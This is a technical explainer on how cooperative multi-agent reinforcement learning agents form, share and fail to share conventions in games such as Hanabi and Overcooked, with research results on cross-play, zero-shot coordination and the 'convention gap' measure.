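Signals about rare situations lose much more reliability. Suppose a signal stands for something that is true only 1 percent of the time, in a game with 20 actions, as in two-player Hanabi. With ε again at 0.1, the partner sees the signal in 90.5 percent of the cases where it applies and 0.5 percent of the cases where it does not. Because cases where it does not apply are 99 times as common, the signal is right only 65 percent of the time. If acting on a false alarm lowers the team's score enough, the partner should ignore the signal, and the sender then gains nothing by sending it. At ε = 1, the action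 carries no information, so the partner's belief does not change.

Turning exploration off early makes signals clear but leaves the agents with whatever conventions they have found by then. Hu and Foerster note that the Q-learning agent in *The Hanabi Challenge* did this, cutting ε to zero after a short initial phase. Like exploration, a high entropy coefficient makes signals less clear, because it rewards the sender for acting at random.

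### Exploring with whole mappings

The Bayesian action decoder, or BAD, lets the team explore without blurring its signals. It needs a clear division between public information, which every player has, and private information such as the cards in a partner's hand. From the public information alone, all players can compute the same probabilities for what is hidden. This is the public belief. A turn then goes as follows:

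1. An imaginary coordinator, who knows only the public information, picks a complete mapping from private observations to actions. In the cat-and-dog game, this could be "light on for a cat, light off for a dog".
2. The acting player looks at the private observation and takes the action that the mapping prescribes for it.
3. Everyone sees the action and knows the mapping, so everyone rules out the observations for which the mapping prescribes something else. The result is the new public belief.

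The coordinator explores by drawing mappings at random. All players use the same random numbers, agreed before the game, so they always know which mapping is in force. If the coordinator tries the reverse mapping, with the light on for a dog, Bob still reads the bulb correctly the first time. He only has to learn to guess "dog" when the public belief assigns probability 1 to a dog. He can learn this under any mapping, which removes the deadlock where the receiver ignores the sender's signals and so has no informative signals to learn from.

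The exact version is feasible only in tiny games. Four actions and two pets give 16 mappings from pets to actions, but the number grows exponentially with the number of possible observations. Foerster and colleagues therefore had a neural network choose an action for each observation separately and tracked a probability for each card instead of each full hand. They estimated the updates from 3,000 sampled hands during training and 20,000 in the final test.

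In two-player Hanabi, BAD averaged 24.174 out of 25 and got a perfect score in 58.6 percent of games when teams that lost all their lives kept their points. When those teams scored zero instead, the same agent averaged 23.917. In one of its conventions, a hint of "red" or "yellow" means that the partner's newest card is playable, and the partner played that card next in over 80 percent of cases. Foerster and colleagues estimate that about 40 percent of the information came through conventions and the rest from literal hints and card counting.

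BAD was the best published two-player agent at the time, but its lead over standard learning was small. The same paper trained two ordinary networks with memory but no belief update based on partners' actions. The better one averaged 23.919 under the lenient rule, so the deadlock did not stop standard methods from finding useful conventions in Hanabi. One likely reason is that a hint helps a little even when the partner takes it literally, which gives both players a starting point.

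BAD also depends on every player knowing the policy that produces the mappings. With an unfamiliar partner, its inferences from the partner's actions would be confident but possibly false.

### Showing partners the intended action

Hu and Foerster found a simpler way to keep exploration from making signals less reliable, the simplified action decoder (SAD). On each turn in training, the agent computes a greedy action, which it would take if it were not exploring, and an exploratory action. The game carries out only the exploratory action, but the partners see both. They can base their inference on the greedy action, which removes all the terms with ε from Bayes' rule. In the example of the rare signal, this raises the partner's confidence from 65 percent back to 100 percent.

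After training, agents are not allowed to pass each other extra information, but they no longer need to, because they have stopped exploring and so the action their partner sees is the greedy one. SAD also doesn't need an explicit public belief, because a network with memory learns to draw the inference from experience.

Both papers used a small card game in which each player holds one of two cards and the second player sees the first player's action. Safe play earns 8, while using the first action to signal the first player's card earns 10. Independent Q-learners averaged about 9.5, and 9.97 when the second player could also see the first player's greedy action.

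The gains in Hanabi were modest. This table shows average self-play scores over 13 training runs. The middle column is for value decomposition networks, which estimate the team's value as a sum of individual contributions. SAD builds on these networks.

| Players | Independent Q-learning | Value decomposition | SAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.77 | 23.83 | 23.87 |
| 3 | 23.02 | 23.71 | 23.69 |
| 4 | 21.99 | 23.03 | 23.27 |
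| 5 | 20.60 | 21.18 | 22.06 |

Only the five-player improvement is large compared with the variation between runs. An extra training task, predicting hidden properties of the game, raised scores with two players, bringing the best run to 24.08, but lowered them with three to five. These were record scores for learning agents in 2019, all achieved with partners from the same run. SAD agents from different runs play together very badly.

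Hand-written programs still did better with three to five players, achieving near-perfect scores. They use codes in which a single hint tells every other player something about their own cards. Hu and Foerster suggest that SAD may miss such codes because it does not deliberately explore different conventions. SAD reveals an agent's current intentions, but if the agent intends the same action for a cat and a dog, its teammate still cannot tell which one it saw.

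### When both partners have to change at once

*Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination* (Hu, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) describes actions that look like mistakes but work because the partner asks what would make them sensible. It introduces them with a call to an emergency line in Oregon, in which the caller ordered a pizza. The caller and dispatcher had not agreed beforehand that "pizza" meant anything. The dispatcher first said it was the wrong number, then realised that the caller was reporting domestic violence and could not speak openly.

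The test case is the trampoline-tiger game. Alice stands on a balcony and Bob stands on the ground next to a lever, which either opens a trampoline or releases a tiger. Only Alice can see which. She jumps or stays, and Bob sees her choice before deciding whether to pull the lever. The team scores 1 for a successful escape, 0 for doing nothing, and a large penalty for a fall or a tiger attack. In the experiment, the trampoline was present 10 percent of the time.

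The best plan is for Alice to jump only above a trampoline and for Bob to pull the lever only if she jumps, which earns 0.1 on average. But suppose they have settled on never jumping and never pulling. If Alice alone starts to jump, she falls. If Bob alone starts to pull the lever when she stays put, he usually meets the tiger. Bob could adopt the rule "pull if she jumps" without lowering the score, but the rule has no effect while Alice never jumps. No change by one agent raises the score, so a method that improves one policy at a time gets no signal that the other plan is better.

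Exploration makes this convention harder to learn. When Alice jumps at random, there is a tiger nine times out of ten, so Bob learns not to pull the lever when she jumps. A sensible Alice would never jump when there is a tiger, and Bob would then be right to pull the lever every time she jumped.

Hu and colleagues start their definition from a blueprint, a policy that all players know and normally follow. A pair of actions, one for Alice and one for Bob, is a self-explaining deviation if it meets three conditions:

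- given what Alice knows, the pair is expected to earn at least as much as the blueprint;
- Alice's action is very unlikely under the blueprint, so that Bob notices it;
- Bob's response depends only on the public belief and Alice's action, so that Alice can predict it.

Their planning method, IMPROVISED, looks for such pairs directly. In its simplest form, it picks the actions a₁ and a₂ that maximise

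E[max(q(s, a₁, a₂), q(s))]

Here, s is what Alice might know, q(s, a₁, a₂) is the expected return if both deviate, and q(s) is the return from the blueprint. The inner maximum reflects that Alice will deviate only when doing so raises the expected return. For jumping and pulling, the tiger contributes 0 and the trampoline 0.1 × 1, so the pair is worth 0.1. Both players can do this calculation from public information and arrive at the same pair. But if two pairs tie, Bob can't tell which one Alice has in mind, so in a fuller version Alice accounts for his uncertainty.

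IMPROVISED found the plan in every run. MAPPO, a version of PPO that gives its value estimates extra information during training, found it in 2 of 20 runs. QMIX, which combines the agents' value estimates into one for the team, did not find it with any of the 24 settings tried. SAD also failed, because making signals clearer does not help if Alice's learned policy never sends one.

Experts in three-player Hanabi use a deviation of this kind called the finesse. The first player gives the third a hint that normally means "play this card", although the card cannot be played yet. The second player sees that playing it would fail, and concludes that the missing card must be the one they have just drawn. They play that card blind, and the third player then plays the hinted card on top of it, so one hint produces two successful plays.

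None of the three kinds of trained agent that Hu and colleagues examined played a finesse. An agent that imitated human games played one in 1,183 suitable situations. When IMPROVISED planned on top of this imitator, it played 51 or 62 finesses in 200 such situations, depending on the version, compared with 15 for a search method that changes one player's actions at a time. Over 100 full games it played 29, and the average score rose from 17.8 to 23.54. Finesses occurred less than once every three games, so most of that rise must come from other joint deviations or from correcting the imitator's weak play. The search also took a lot of computation, and the researchers restricted it to hints for the third player and plays by the second.

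*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) later found a similar gap between people and agents trained by off-belief learning, a method that adds reasoning about partners one level at a time. Hu and colleagues had also tested this method. On the conventions that both used, people did no better than second-level agents. People's advantage came mainly from hints that point to a card other than the ones they touch, as a finesse does, and agents at every level failed to learn these.

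Language models, by contrast, reliably solve the trampoline-tiger game. Hayler and colleagues gave models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro a description of the game and had them write a program for both players. The models could consider a change by Alice and a change by Bob together, instead of having to find both by trial and error. The comparison with MAPPO and QMIX somewhat favors the language models, because they knew the rules from the start and the trampoline was present half the time instead of a tenth. The game also suits reasoning particularly well because a jump has only one sensible explanation, whereas reasoning alone can't determine which pet a light stands for.

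### Writing the conventions in by hand

Hanabi players have already worked out and standardised many conventions, so a designer can supply these instead of waiting for agents to discover them. Bredell, Engelbrecht and Schoeman (2024), in *Augmenting the action space with conventions to improve multi-agent cooperation in Hanabi*, add them to the list of actions that an agent can choose from. They write a convention with m steps as

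c = ⟨m, λ¹, π¹, λ², π², …, λᵐ, πᵐ⟩

Each λ is a condition that an agent can check from its own observation to see whether the step is available. Each π turns the step into an ordinary move. In a simple two-step convention, the first step could be available when a partner holds a playable card, and the move would be a hint that singles out that card. The second step would be available to a player who has just received such a hint, and the move would be to play the card.

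The agent that starts a convention cannot announce which one it is using, and each partner chooses whether to "subscribe" by taking the next step. A partner that sees a better option can drop the convention or start a different one. Agents can also still take ordinary actions, since no convention step may be available on some turns.

This avoids the deadlock because the signal has a meaning, and the receiver has a matching response, before training begins. The agents only need to learn when each convention is worth using. Bredell and colleagues added conventions to Rainbow, a standard form of deep Q-learning, and found that training took much less time with any number of players and that final scores rose with three to five. Rainbow had plenty of room to improve. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, it averaged 20.64 with two players and 15.26 with five, while the best hand-written program scores 24.89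 with five.

The method assumes that people already have good conventions for the task, that a designer can state them as exact conditions and moves, and that all partners have the same list. Bredell and colleagues report that agents from separate training runs also cooperate better. However, those agents share much more than a general learning method, so this is an easier problem than zero-shot coordination. The researchers hope that agents will eventually define such conventions themselves during training, but expect this to be difficult.

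## Why separate training runs settle on incompatible conventions

Two teams can each learn an excellent convention and still fail when they swap members. The standard explanation rests on five premises:

1. Self-play training looks for the joint policy that earns the most with the agent's own training partner.
2. In many games, several joint policies reach that maximum.
3. These joint policies do not fit each other, so an agent that follows one scores badly with a partner that follows another.
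4. Chance in training, such as the random starting weights, decides which of them a run ends up with.
5. A new partner comes from a different run.

If all five hold, an agent will often score badly with a new partner, even if it did well in training. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use the example of robots that learn to swerve left or right when they meet to make this argument. Their example is the same as the driving game.

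### Why the problem does not arise in chess

Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, where incompatible conventions are not a concern. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player wins what the other loses, optimal strategies are interchangeable. Treutlein and colleagues credit this result to John Nash's 1951 work.

Let u be the first player's winnings. Run A finds the equilibrium (x, y) and run B finds (x′, y′). When A's first player meets B's second player,

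u(x, y) ≤ u(x, y′) ≤ u(x′, y′)

The left inequality holds because y is the second player's best reply to x, so any other reply gives the first player at least as much. The right one holds because x′ is the first player's best reply to y′. Swapping the two runs gives u(x′, y′) ≤ u(x′, y) ≤ u(x, y), so all four values are equal, and each program does as well against an opponent from the other run as against the one it trained with.

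With a shared reward, the second player also wants u to be high, which reverses the left inequality. The two inequalities then show only that u(x, y′) is no higher than u(x, y) or u(x′, y′). A mixed team therefore can't outscore either original team, and it can do far worse.

### The lever game under self-play

The lever game, with nine levers worth 1 and one worth 0.9, satisfies every premise. Suppose a player's partner starts out pulling lever 4, a 1-point lever, in 11 percent of games and each of the others in about 9.9 percent. Pulling lever 4 then earns the player 0.11 on average, any other 1-point lever 0.099, and the 0.9 lever 0.089. Training makes the player more likely to pull lever 4, which raises the partner's average reward for pulling it too. The small initial bias grows until both players always pull lever 4 and earn 1.

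Hu and colleagues ran this experiment with 30 seeds. They computed each training step exactly instead of estimating it from sampled games, so the runs could differ only in where they started. That was enough. The agents earned 1.0 with their own partners and failed with agents from other runs. Two runs settle on the same lever with probability 1/9, so the average cross-play return is

(1/9) × 1 + (8/9) × 0 ≈ 0.11

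Any particular pair scores either 1 or 0, and more training would only make each agent surer of its lever.

One designer cannot fix this alone. Against a partner from a random self-play run, each 1-point lever earns one ninth of a point on average, and the 0.9-point lever earns nothing. Hu and colleagues' Other-Play method chooses the 0.9-point lever, which earns points only if the partner's designer has adopted the same method.

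### The Hanabi result of 2020

Hu and colleagues then found the same pattern in Hanabi. They trained twelve two-player SAD agents, using three seeds for each of four slightly different network designs, and had every pair play 10,000 games. With their own training partners, the agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25. With agents from other runs, they averaged 2.52. Leaving out the worst agent raised that average only to 3.02, so a single failed run does not explain the low score.

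To find out what went wrong, the researchers recorded which moves tended to follow which hints. One agent used a hint of a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card in its hand. An agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. Each such misreading can lose the team a life, so a few can ruin a game that was going well.

For several years, this result was the standard evidence that self-play produces incompatible conventions. It shows that agents trained separately can fail badly together in a game that each plays almost perfectly in self-play. It is weaker evidence about how much of that failure comes from chance, because the twelve agents differed in network design as well as random seed.

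### Unfamiliar states in Overcooked

A low cross-play score can have causes other than incompatible conventions. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) point out two in *OvercookedV2*. A run may have learned badly, or an agent may know what to do only in the situations that its own partner produces. In the second case, the agent may get stuck when an unfamiliar partner puts a plate on a different counter, even though the plate's position doesn't conflict with the agent's conventions.

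Their Button Game isolates this last cause. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each press lights a numbered bulb, and whether the number is odd or even depends only on the pet. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the pet. He needs no agreement with Alice, because the bulb identifies the pet whichever button she presses. Ten self-play teams still failed when they swapped members, since each Bob had learned to read only the bulbs that his own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with the Alices from all ten teams.

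Gessler and colleagues then tested how much of the gap in Overcooked has the same origin. They trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and ten more with a change to the starting states:

1. All ten agents play some episodes with each other, and every tenth state from these episodes goes into a common store.
2. Each agent continues to train only with itself, but each episode starts from a state drawn at random from the store.
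3. The researchers refill the store and repeat, ten times in all.

The agents thus practise in situations that strangers produce, without training with one. The table gives self-play scores followed by cross-play scores. The last column shows the scores that Kang, Lee and colleagues later obtained from ordinary self-play in four of the same kitchens (*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, 2026).

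| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, 2025 | Mixed starting states, 2025 | Ordinary self-play, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 259 / 255 | 253 / 187 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 277 / 276 | not listed |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 | 287 / 41 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 | 200 / 10 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 | 158 / 32 |

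In Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, agents trained with ordinary self-play scored almost as well in cross-play as in self-play. Gessler and colleagues suggest that these kitchens have few high-scoring strategies. If so, the premise that many joint policies reach the maximum score fails there. In the other three kitchens, cross-play scores improved a lot, and the researchers conclude that most of the gap between self-play and cross-play comes from unfamiliar states and that the original Overcooked is a poor test of zero-shot coordination.

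Forced Coordination supports that conclusion best, since only 8 of the 61 points of difference remained. In Coordination Ring, 71 of 118 points remained. Either real conventions account for much of that remainder, or the store still missed many states. The runs were also no longer fully independent, because all ten agents drew their starting states from one store that their own games had filled. Sharing starting states could have nudged the agents towards similar habits, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from better preparation.

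The 2026 scores are a further reason for caution. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, two research teams measured gaps of 61 and 190 points using closely related versions of PPO. Much of the gap must therefore depend on details of the training setup.

### Where the conventions really clash

Gessler and colleagues judged the old kitchens too easy, so they built new ones in which cooks see only their surroundings and often only one cook can see the recipe. In one pair of kitchens, this cook can press a button that shows the recipe to the other, for a small penalty. Self-play agents avoid the penalty by inventing a code, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. Separately trained partners who don't know the code stall or keep delivering the wrong soup, which loses points.

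In the simpler of these two kitchens, ordinary self-play agents scored 154 with their own partners and −55 with unfamiliar ones (cross-play). Training from mixed starting states raised the cross-play score only to −17 there, and lowered it from −12 to −16 in the larger kitchen. An agent can see an onion on the middle counter many times in training and still not know what a new partner means by putting it there.

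Mixed starting states helped more in another new kitchen, where the informed cook shows the recipe by starting to cook it. They raised cross-play scores from 36 to 112, with self-play scores near 170. This may be because an ingredient in the pot is a less arbitrary signal than one on a counter.

Conventions can also clash when every agent can see everything. In Kang and colleagues' Multi-Destination Spread, four agents start together in the centre of a small grid and must each reach a different goal. There are 24 ways to assign the four goals, and agents from separate training runs may learn different ones. Agents trained with IPPO scored 990 in self-play and 77.4 in cross-play.

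Even here, incompatible assignments cannot be the whole explanation, because an agent that sees another heading for its goal could switch to a free one. Agents that Kang and colleagues trained with more varied partners scored 957 with unfamiliar partners. The IPPO agents preferred one assignment and also had no practice in giving it up.

### Agents that stop looking

*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) studied an extreme version of this. In its Prediction Game, four agents each choose an action at every step and predict what the other three will choose. They share a reward for accurate predictions. Each agent sees the previous actions of its two neighbours, so it could in principle use those actions to work out what the neighbours will do next.

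The researchers trained agents with and without memory. They also trained "blind" versions that received no observations at all. After training, they replaced two of the four agents with fixed partners that moved through the available actions in a regular cycle. These are the average scores:

| Agents | With their training partners | With two fixed partners |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, can see | 9.97 | 4.80 |
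| No memory, can see | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Memory, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| No memory, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

An agent without memory or sight behaves the same way at every step, so it can earn 9.23 only if each member of the team nearly always repeats one action and the others have learned which action that is. The agents that could see had learned something similar, as their actions depended very little on what they observed or remembered.

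The drop with fixed partners is about as large as it could be. A learner that still predicted its one remaining teammate perfectly and guessed the other two at random among four actions would be right half the time.

Tessera and colleagues then trained new agents from scratch alongside the two fixed partners, which started each episode at a random point in their cycles. Agents with memory now learned to identify the cycles and did well. Agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. Since the same networks could learn to watch their partners when they had to, Tessera and colleagues blame benchmark design, arguing that agents won't learn anything better than a fixed routine if one is enough to solve the task.

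The rules of the Prediction Game were the same in both experiments, and only the partners changed, from agents that adapt to agents that don't. The result therefore counts at least as much against self-play as against the benchmark. Benchmark designers can add a random element so that fixed routines stop working, but car designers can't remove the need for drivers to agree on a side of the road.

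The case study also does not explain the failures in Hanabi. Tessera and colleagues found that Hanabi agents' actions depended strongly on their observations, as one would expect, because a convention about hints works only if the partner's actions depend on the hints. The SAD agents that failed to coordinate responded to their partners' hints but misinterpreted them.

The criticism applies more strongly to other benchmarks. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, examined agents trained with IPPO and MAPPO in 37 scenarios and found that memory significantly improved scores in only 16. In all five original Overcooked kitchens, the agents' simultaneous actions were more closely linked than their current observations could explain, which suggests a fixed routine. One agent's past behaviour helped to predict its partner's next action in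 only two of those five kitchens, but in all eleven OvercookedV2 kitchens. These results cover only what the two algorithms learned, and another algorithm might solve the same kitchens differently.

### Does chance have to pick the convention?

The easiest premise to challenge is that chance in training decides which convention a run ends up with. It clearly holds for the lever game under self-play, where a training method has no basis for preferring one 1-point lever to another, so each should come up about equally often over many runs.

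The five colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so if one run learns that a "red" hint means "play your newest card", another is just as likely to learn that "blue" means this. Ranks are not interchangeable, because a 1 must be played before a 2 of the same colour. If a training method tends towards conventions based on ranks, or towards ones that stay close to a hint's literal meaning, separate runs may arrive at the same convention without any prior agreement.

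In their 2020 experiments, Hu and colleagues trained twelve SAD agents with Hu and Foerster's extra task, predicting whether each card was playable, safe to discard or unknown. The agents' self-play score was 24.09, almost the same as without the task, but their cross-play score rose from 2.52 to 17.65. Although the task was not designed to make conventions compatible, Hu and colleagues think it encouraged agents to rely on what hints literally reveal.

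A published self-play agent, chosen for a separate test with people because of its good cross-play, scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed. So even in 2020, cross-play between Hanabi agents trained by self-play ranged from very poor to fairly good, depending on the setup. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) reports that R3D2, another agent trained by self-play, plays as well with copies trained from other seeds as with itself, although the comparison covers only three seeds.

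Training runs can differ randomly and still produce agents that play well together. Forkel and colleagues provide the clearest example. They raised IPPO's cross-play score in two-player Hanabi from 15.45 to 24.45 by increasing the entropy coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05, even though the starting weights and sampled games were still random.

Keeping the agents' choices random does not work everywhere. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), it closed the gap in OvercookedV2 only after self-play performance had become much worse, and it never closed the gap in a card-matching game. It would not help in the lever game either. Against a partner who pulls levers almost at random, each 1-point lever earns about 0.1 and the remaining lever about 0.09, so nine levers are tied for first place. An agent that then has to commit to one can only pick by chance, and its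 average return with a stranger is still one ninth.

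## How conventions are detected and measured

A network's weights do not show which convention it has learned, so researchers infer conventions from how agents play. Most swap partners between agents from different training runs and compare the scores. A newer approach, so far limited to Hanabi, is to look for moves that succeed more often than the literal content of the hints can explain.

### Reading a cross-play matrix

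Suppose four runs of one program, A to D, learn a two-player card game with a maximum score of 25. Researchers pair the first player of every run with the second player of every run and get these (invented) average scores:

| First player from | Second player from A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 23 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 23 | 24 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 24 | 22 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 23 | 24 |

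The self-play scores on the diagonal are all 24. The twelve cross-play scores average 10.25, so the gap between self-play and cross-play is 13.75 points. But no pair scores close to 10.25. A and B play almost as well together as with their own partners, and so do C and D, while every pair that mixes the two groups scores between 2 and 6. These two blocks of high scores suggest two conventions. The blocks are easy to see only because the table lists compatible runs side by side. In the order A, C, B, D, high and low scores would alternate.

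With dozens of runs, researchers leave the sorting to software. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) measures the similarity of two runs i and j by dividing their cross-play scores by their self-play scores:

s(i, j) = [J(i¹, j²) + J(j¹, i²)] / [J(i¹, i²) + J(j¹, j²)]

This gives 46/48 = 0.96 for A and B, and 6/48 = 0.13 for A and C. A clustering algorithm then groups the runs that are most similar. When two runs score zero both separately and together, the formula is undefined, and the paper sets their similarity to 1 because both have failed at the task.

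Two bad policies can be perfectly compatible. In Yokai, for example, Forkel and colleagues closed the gap between self-play and cross-play only by setting the entropy coefficient so high that the agents could no longer learn effectively.

They also describe a small game that shows why the gap is a poor way to rank methods. Two players each choose action 1, 2 or 3. They score 2 if both choose 1 or both choose 2, −2 if one chooses 1 and the other 2, and 1 if either chooses 3. If self-play runs settle on 1 and 2 equally often, their agents score 2 with their own partners and 0 on average with agents from other runs. Agents that always choose 3 score 1 with anyone, so they have no gap. Agents that choose at random also have no gap, but they score only 0.56. Telling these last two apart requires looking at the cross-play score itself.

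### How certain the average is

The twelve cross-play scores in the example come from only four training runs. Each run contributes to six scores, so one failed run would spoil half the sample. Forkel and colleagues point out that earlier papers calculate the standard error, the typical distance between a measured average and the true one, as if all the scores were independent. The stated error is therefore wrong, although the average is right in the long run.

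In the example, the usual formula gives a standard error of 2.7 points. Suppose each new run is equally likely to learn either convention, and that pairs score 22.75 within a convention and 4 across conventions. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, their averages would typically be off by 3.8 points. In one experiment out of eight, all four runs would learn the same convention. The gap would then almost disappear, and the usual formula would give a standard error near zero.

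Forkel and colleagues propose using each run in only one pairing, so that the scores are independent. Four independent scores for a two-player game then require eight runs. This takes a lot of computing time, since a single run of two-player Hanabi took them more than 40 hours. For their main Hanabi results, they kept the usual formula and four seeds per setting. Those results are still unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers picked the entropy coefficient using one set of seeds, then trained new sets with two network designs, and both reached the same cross-play score to within 0.01 points.

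### Different seeds or different programs

A proper test of zero-shot coordination would require several teams to write their own programs, so researchers usually train one program with several seeds and hope the result carries over to independently written programs. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) checked whether it does.

Researchers trained agents to play Yokai with Other-Play, a method that discourages arbitrary choices between symmetrical options. Starting from IPPO, they made 22 implementations that differed in network type, entropy coefficient, and smaller details such as starting weights, number of layers and learning-rate schedule. Training each with eight seeds produced 176 policies. They dropped 11 implementations with an average self-play score below 5, because they could learn little about coordination from agents that can't play the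 game.

Among the other 11, agents from different seeds of the same implementation averaged 4.89 together (95 percent confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17), and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94). Changing the implementation therefore lowered the average score by only 0.04 beyond the loss from changing the seed.

One implementation had three noticeably weak seeds out of eight. If every seed plays every other, these three take part in 18 of the 28 pairings. Wolski and colleagues avoided this repetition by using each seed in only one pair, as Forkel and colleagues had proposed. The weak seeds still affect the average, since they would appear in two or three of the four pairs, but the stated error then reflects the small number of runs.

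The result is reassuring for Other-Play, but it covers only one method in one game, built on one learning algorithm. The same team also made all 22 versions, so the result does not show what happens when two teams interpret a description differently. Plain IPPO may be more sensitive to differences between versions, since changing its entropy coefficient alone shifted its cross-play score in Hanabi by nine points.

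A harder test pairs agents with partners trained by other methods. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) argues that cross-play within one method is not rigorous enough. It also reports a score, proposed by Lucas and Allen in 2022, for how each agent plays with 40 partners from four kinds of self-play training. Scores depend heavily on the choice of partners. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested three self-play methods in Hanabi. SAD agents averaged 14.12 with other SAD agents and 11.32 with agents trained by the other two methods. Value decomposition networks averaged less with each other (7.70) than with agents trained by the other methods (9.97).

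Yu and colleagues also investigated why some pairs of strangers do so much better than others. For all 900 pairings of 30 agents, they recorded how often an agent's training partner would have made the same move as the new partner it was playing with. The correlation between this rate and the score was between 0.87 and 0.91, depending on the method.

That relationship is strong, but similar moves do not guarantee compatibility. Two Hanabi players who agree on nearly every move can still lose a game because they interpret one hint differently.

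### The convention gap in Hanabi

Some researchers use "convention gap" for the difference between self-play and cross-play. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, use it for something else, and the term has their meaning from here on:

convention gap = predicted failure rate of the cards played − actual failure rate

The prediction uses only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player can see. It ignores why the partner may have chosen a particular hint.

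A single card shows how the calculation works. Suppose the partner has hinted yellow, green, purple and 1, and none of these hints touched a certain card. The card must then be red or blue, with a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 can be played. The player can also see one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3 in the partner's hand and the discard pile. The player's other cards arrived after the hints, so they add no information. These copies remain unseen:

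| Possible card | Unseen copies | Playable now? |
|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3, red 4, red 5 | 1 each | No |
| Blue 2 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | No |

Five of the eight unseen copies would fail, so the predicted failure rate is 62.5 percent. If players who choose such cards fail only 10 percent of the time, they must be using information that this calculation leaves out.

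Fukushima and colleagues applied the measure to 9,017 plays by people on a public Hanabi website and to five levels of agents trained by off-belief learning. Agents at the first level learn to take hints literally, and those at each higher level may read more into them. All the agents played with copies of themselves.

| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap (percentage points) | Average score |
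|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.57 | 21.09 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.40 | 23.45 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.91 | 23.97 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.88 | 24.05 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.68 | 24.16 |
| People | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.16 | 18.5 |

Higher-level agents played cards that looked riskier on a literal reading, yet they failed less often than level 1 agents. People had the largest gap between predicted and actual failure rates but the lowest average score, so the gap does not measure skill. The gap can't exceed the predicted failure rate, so it is zero for a player who only plays cards that are certain to succeed, however informative the partner is. It is calculated only from plays, so it would not directly show a convention about which card to discard.

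The convention gap, unlike a cross-play matrix, can show where in the game a convention operates. Fukushima and Puphal found that about three quarters of level 5's gap came from playing a card immediately after a hint about its colour. A colour hint does not reveal rank, so 41.1 percent of these plays should have failed, but only 0.8 percent did. Level-5 agents evidently treat a colour hint as an instruction to play. People had almost the same gap in this situation.

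After finesse-like hints, where the player responds by playing a card that the hint did not touch, people had a much larger gap than level 5. The gap was +61.3 percentage points for people and +13.7 for level 5 after colour hints, and +41.1 and +10.3 after rank hints. In the clearest cases, people played a card that no hint had touched. If the hints were read literally, 69.6 percent of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7 percent did. There were only 193 such plays, but a second collection of 1,858 human games showed the same pattern.

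### Blocking conventions

A large gap in some situation does not mean that the team depends on that situation. To test whether it does, Fukushima and Puphal blocked level-5 agents from making the eight kinds of play that contributed most to the gap. Whenever an agent preferred a blocked play, it had to make its next-best move.

Blocking the eight kinds one at a time lowered the score by 0.77 points in total, but blocking them all at once lowered it by 1.84. The agents seem to have had substitutes. When they could not play a card immediately after a colour hint, they often played it a turn later, and the hint kept its meaning. Blocking all eight kinds at once also removed many of these substitutes.

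Any interference with an agent's moves is likely to lower the score, so the researchers also blocked plays at random for comparison. Blocking the kind of play that contributed most to the gap lowered the score by 0.39 points, while blocking random plays equally often lowered it by 0.27. The joint block lowered the score by about 0.81 points more than random blocking would have. This figure is less certain because the researchers had not blocked random plays that often and had to extrapolate. The agents also had no chance to retrain, which might have recovered some of the loss.

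### Does a positive gap prove a convention?

Fukushima and colleagues proved that the convention gap approaches zero over many games if three conditions hold:

- the shuffle is fair;
- the partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through what those choices literally reveal;
- the player uses only information from the game itself.

They checked the proof with simulated partners that picked one of the player's cards at random and named its colour or rank. Across 2.06 million plays, the gap was −0.01 percentage points. If the first and third conditions hold, a persistent nonzero gap shows that the partner's choices revealed more than their literal content, but not that the two players share a convention.

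A gap can be positive just because a partner prefers to hint playable cards. When Fukushima and colleagues paired such a program with one that always plays a card just hinted, the gap was +15.50 percentage points. One could call this pair of rules a convention, since the hints could equally have marked cards to discard. But Fukushima and colleagues also tested a player that ignored its partner's reasons for hinting and played its safest card whenever the literal risk was at most 35 percent. With two partners that hinted playable cards, this player still had gaps of +1.21 and +1.65, because the cards it had learned about tended to be good ones. Level 1's gap of +1.57 is about the same size, so it can be explained without a convention.

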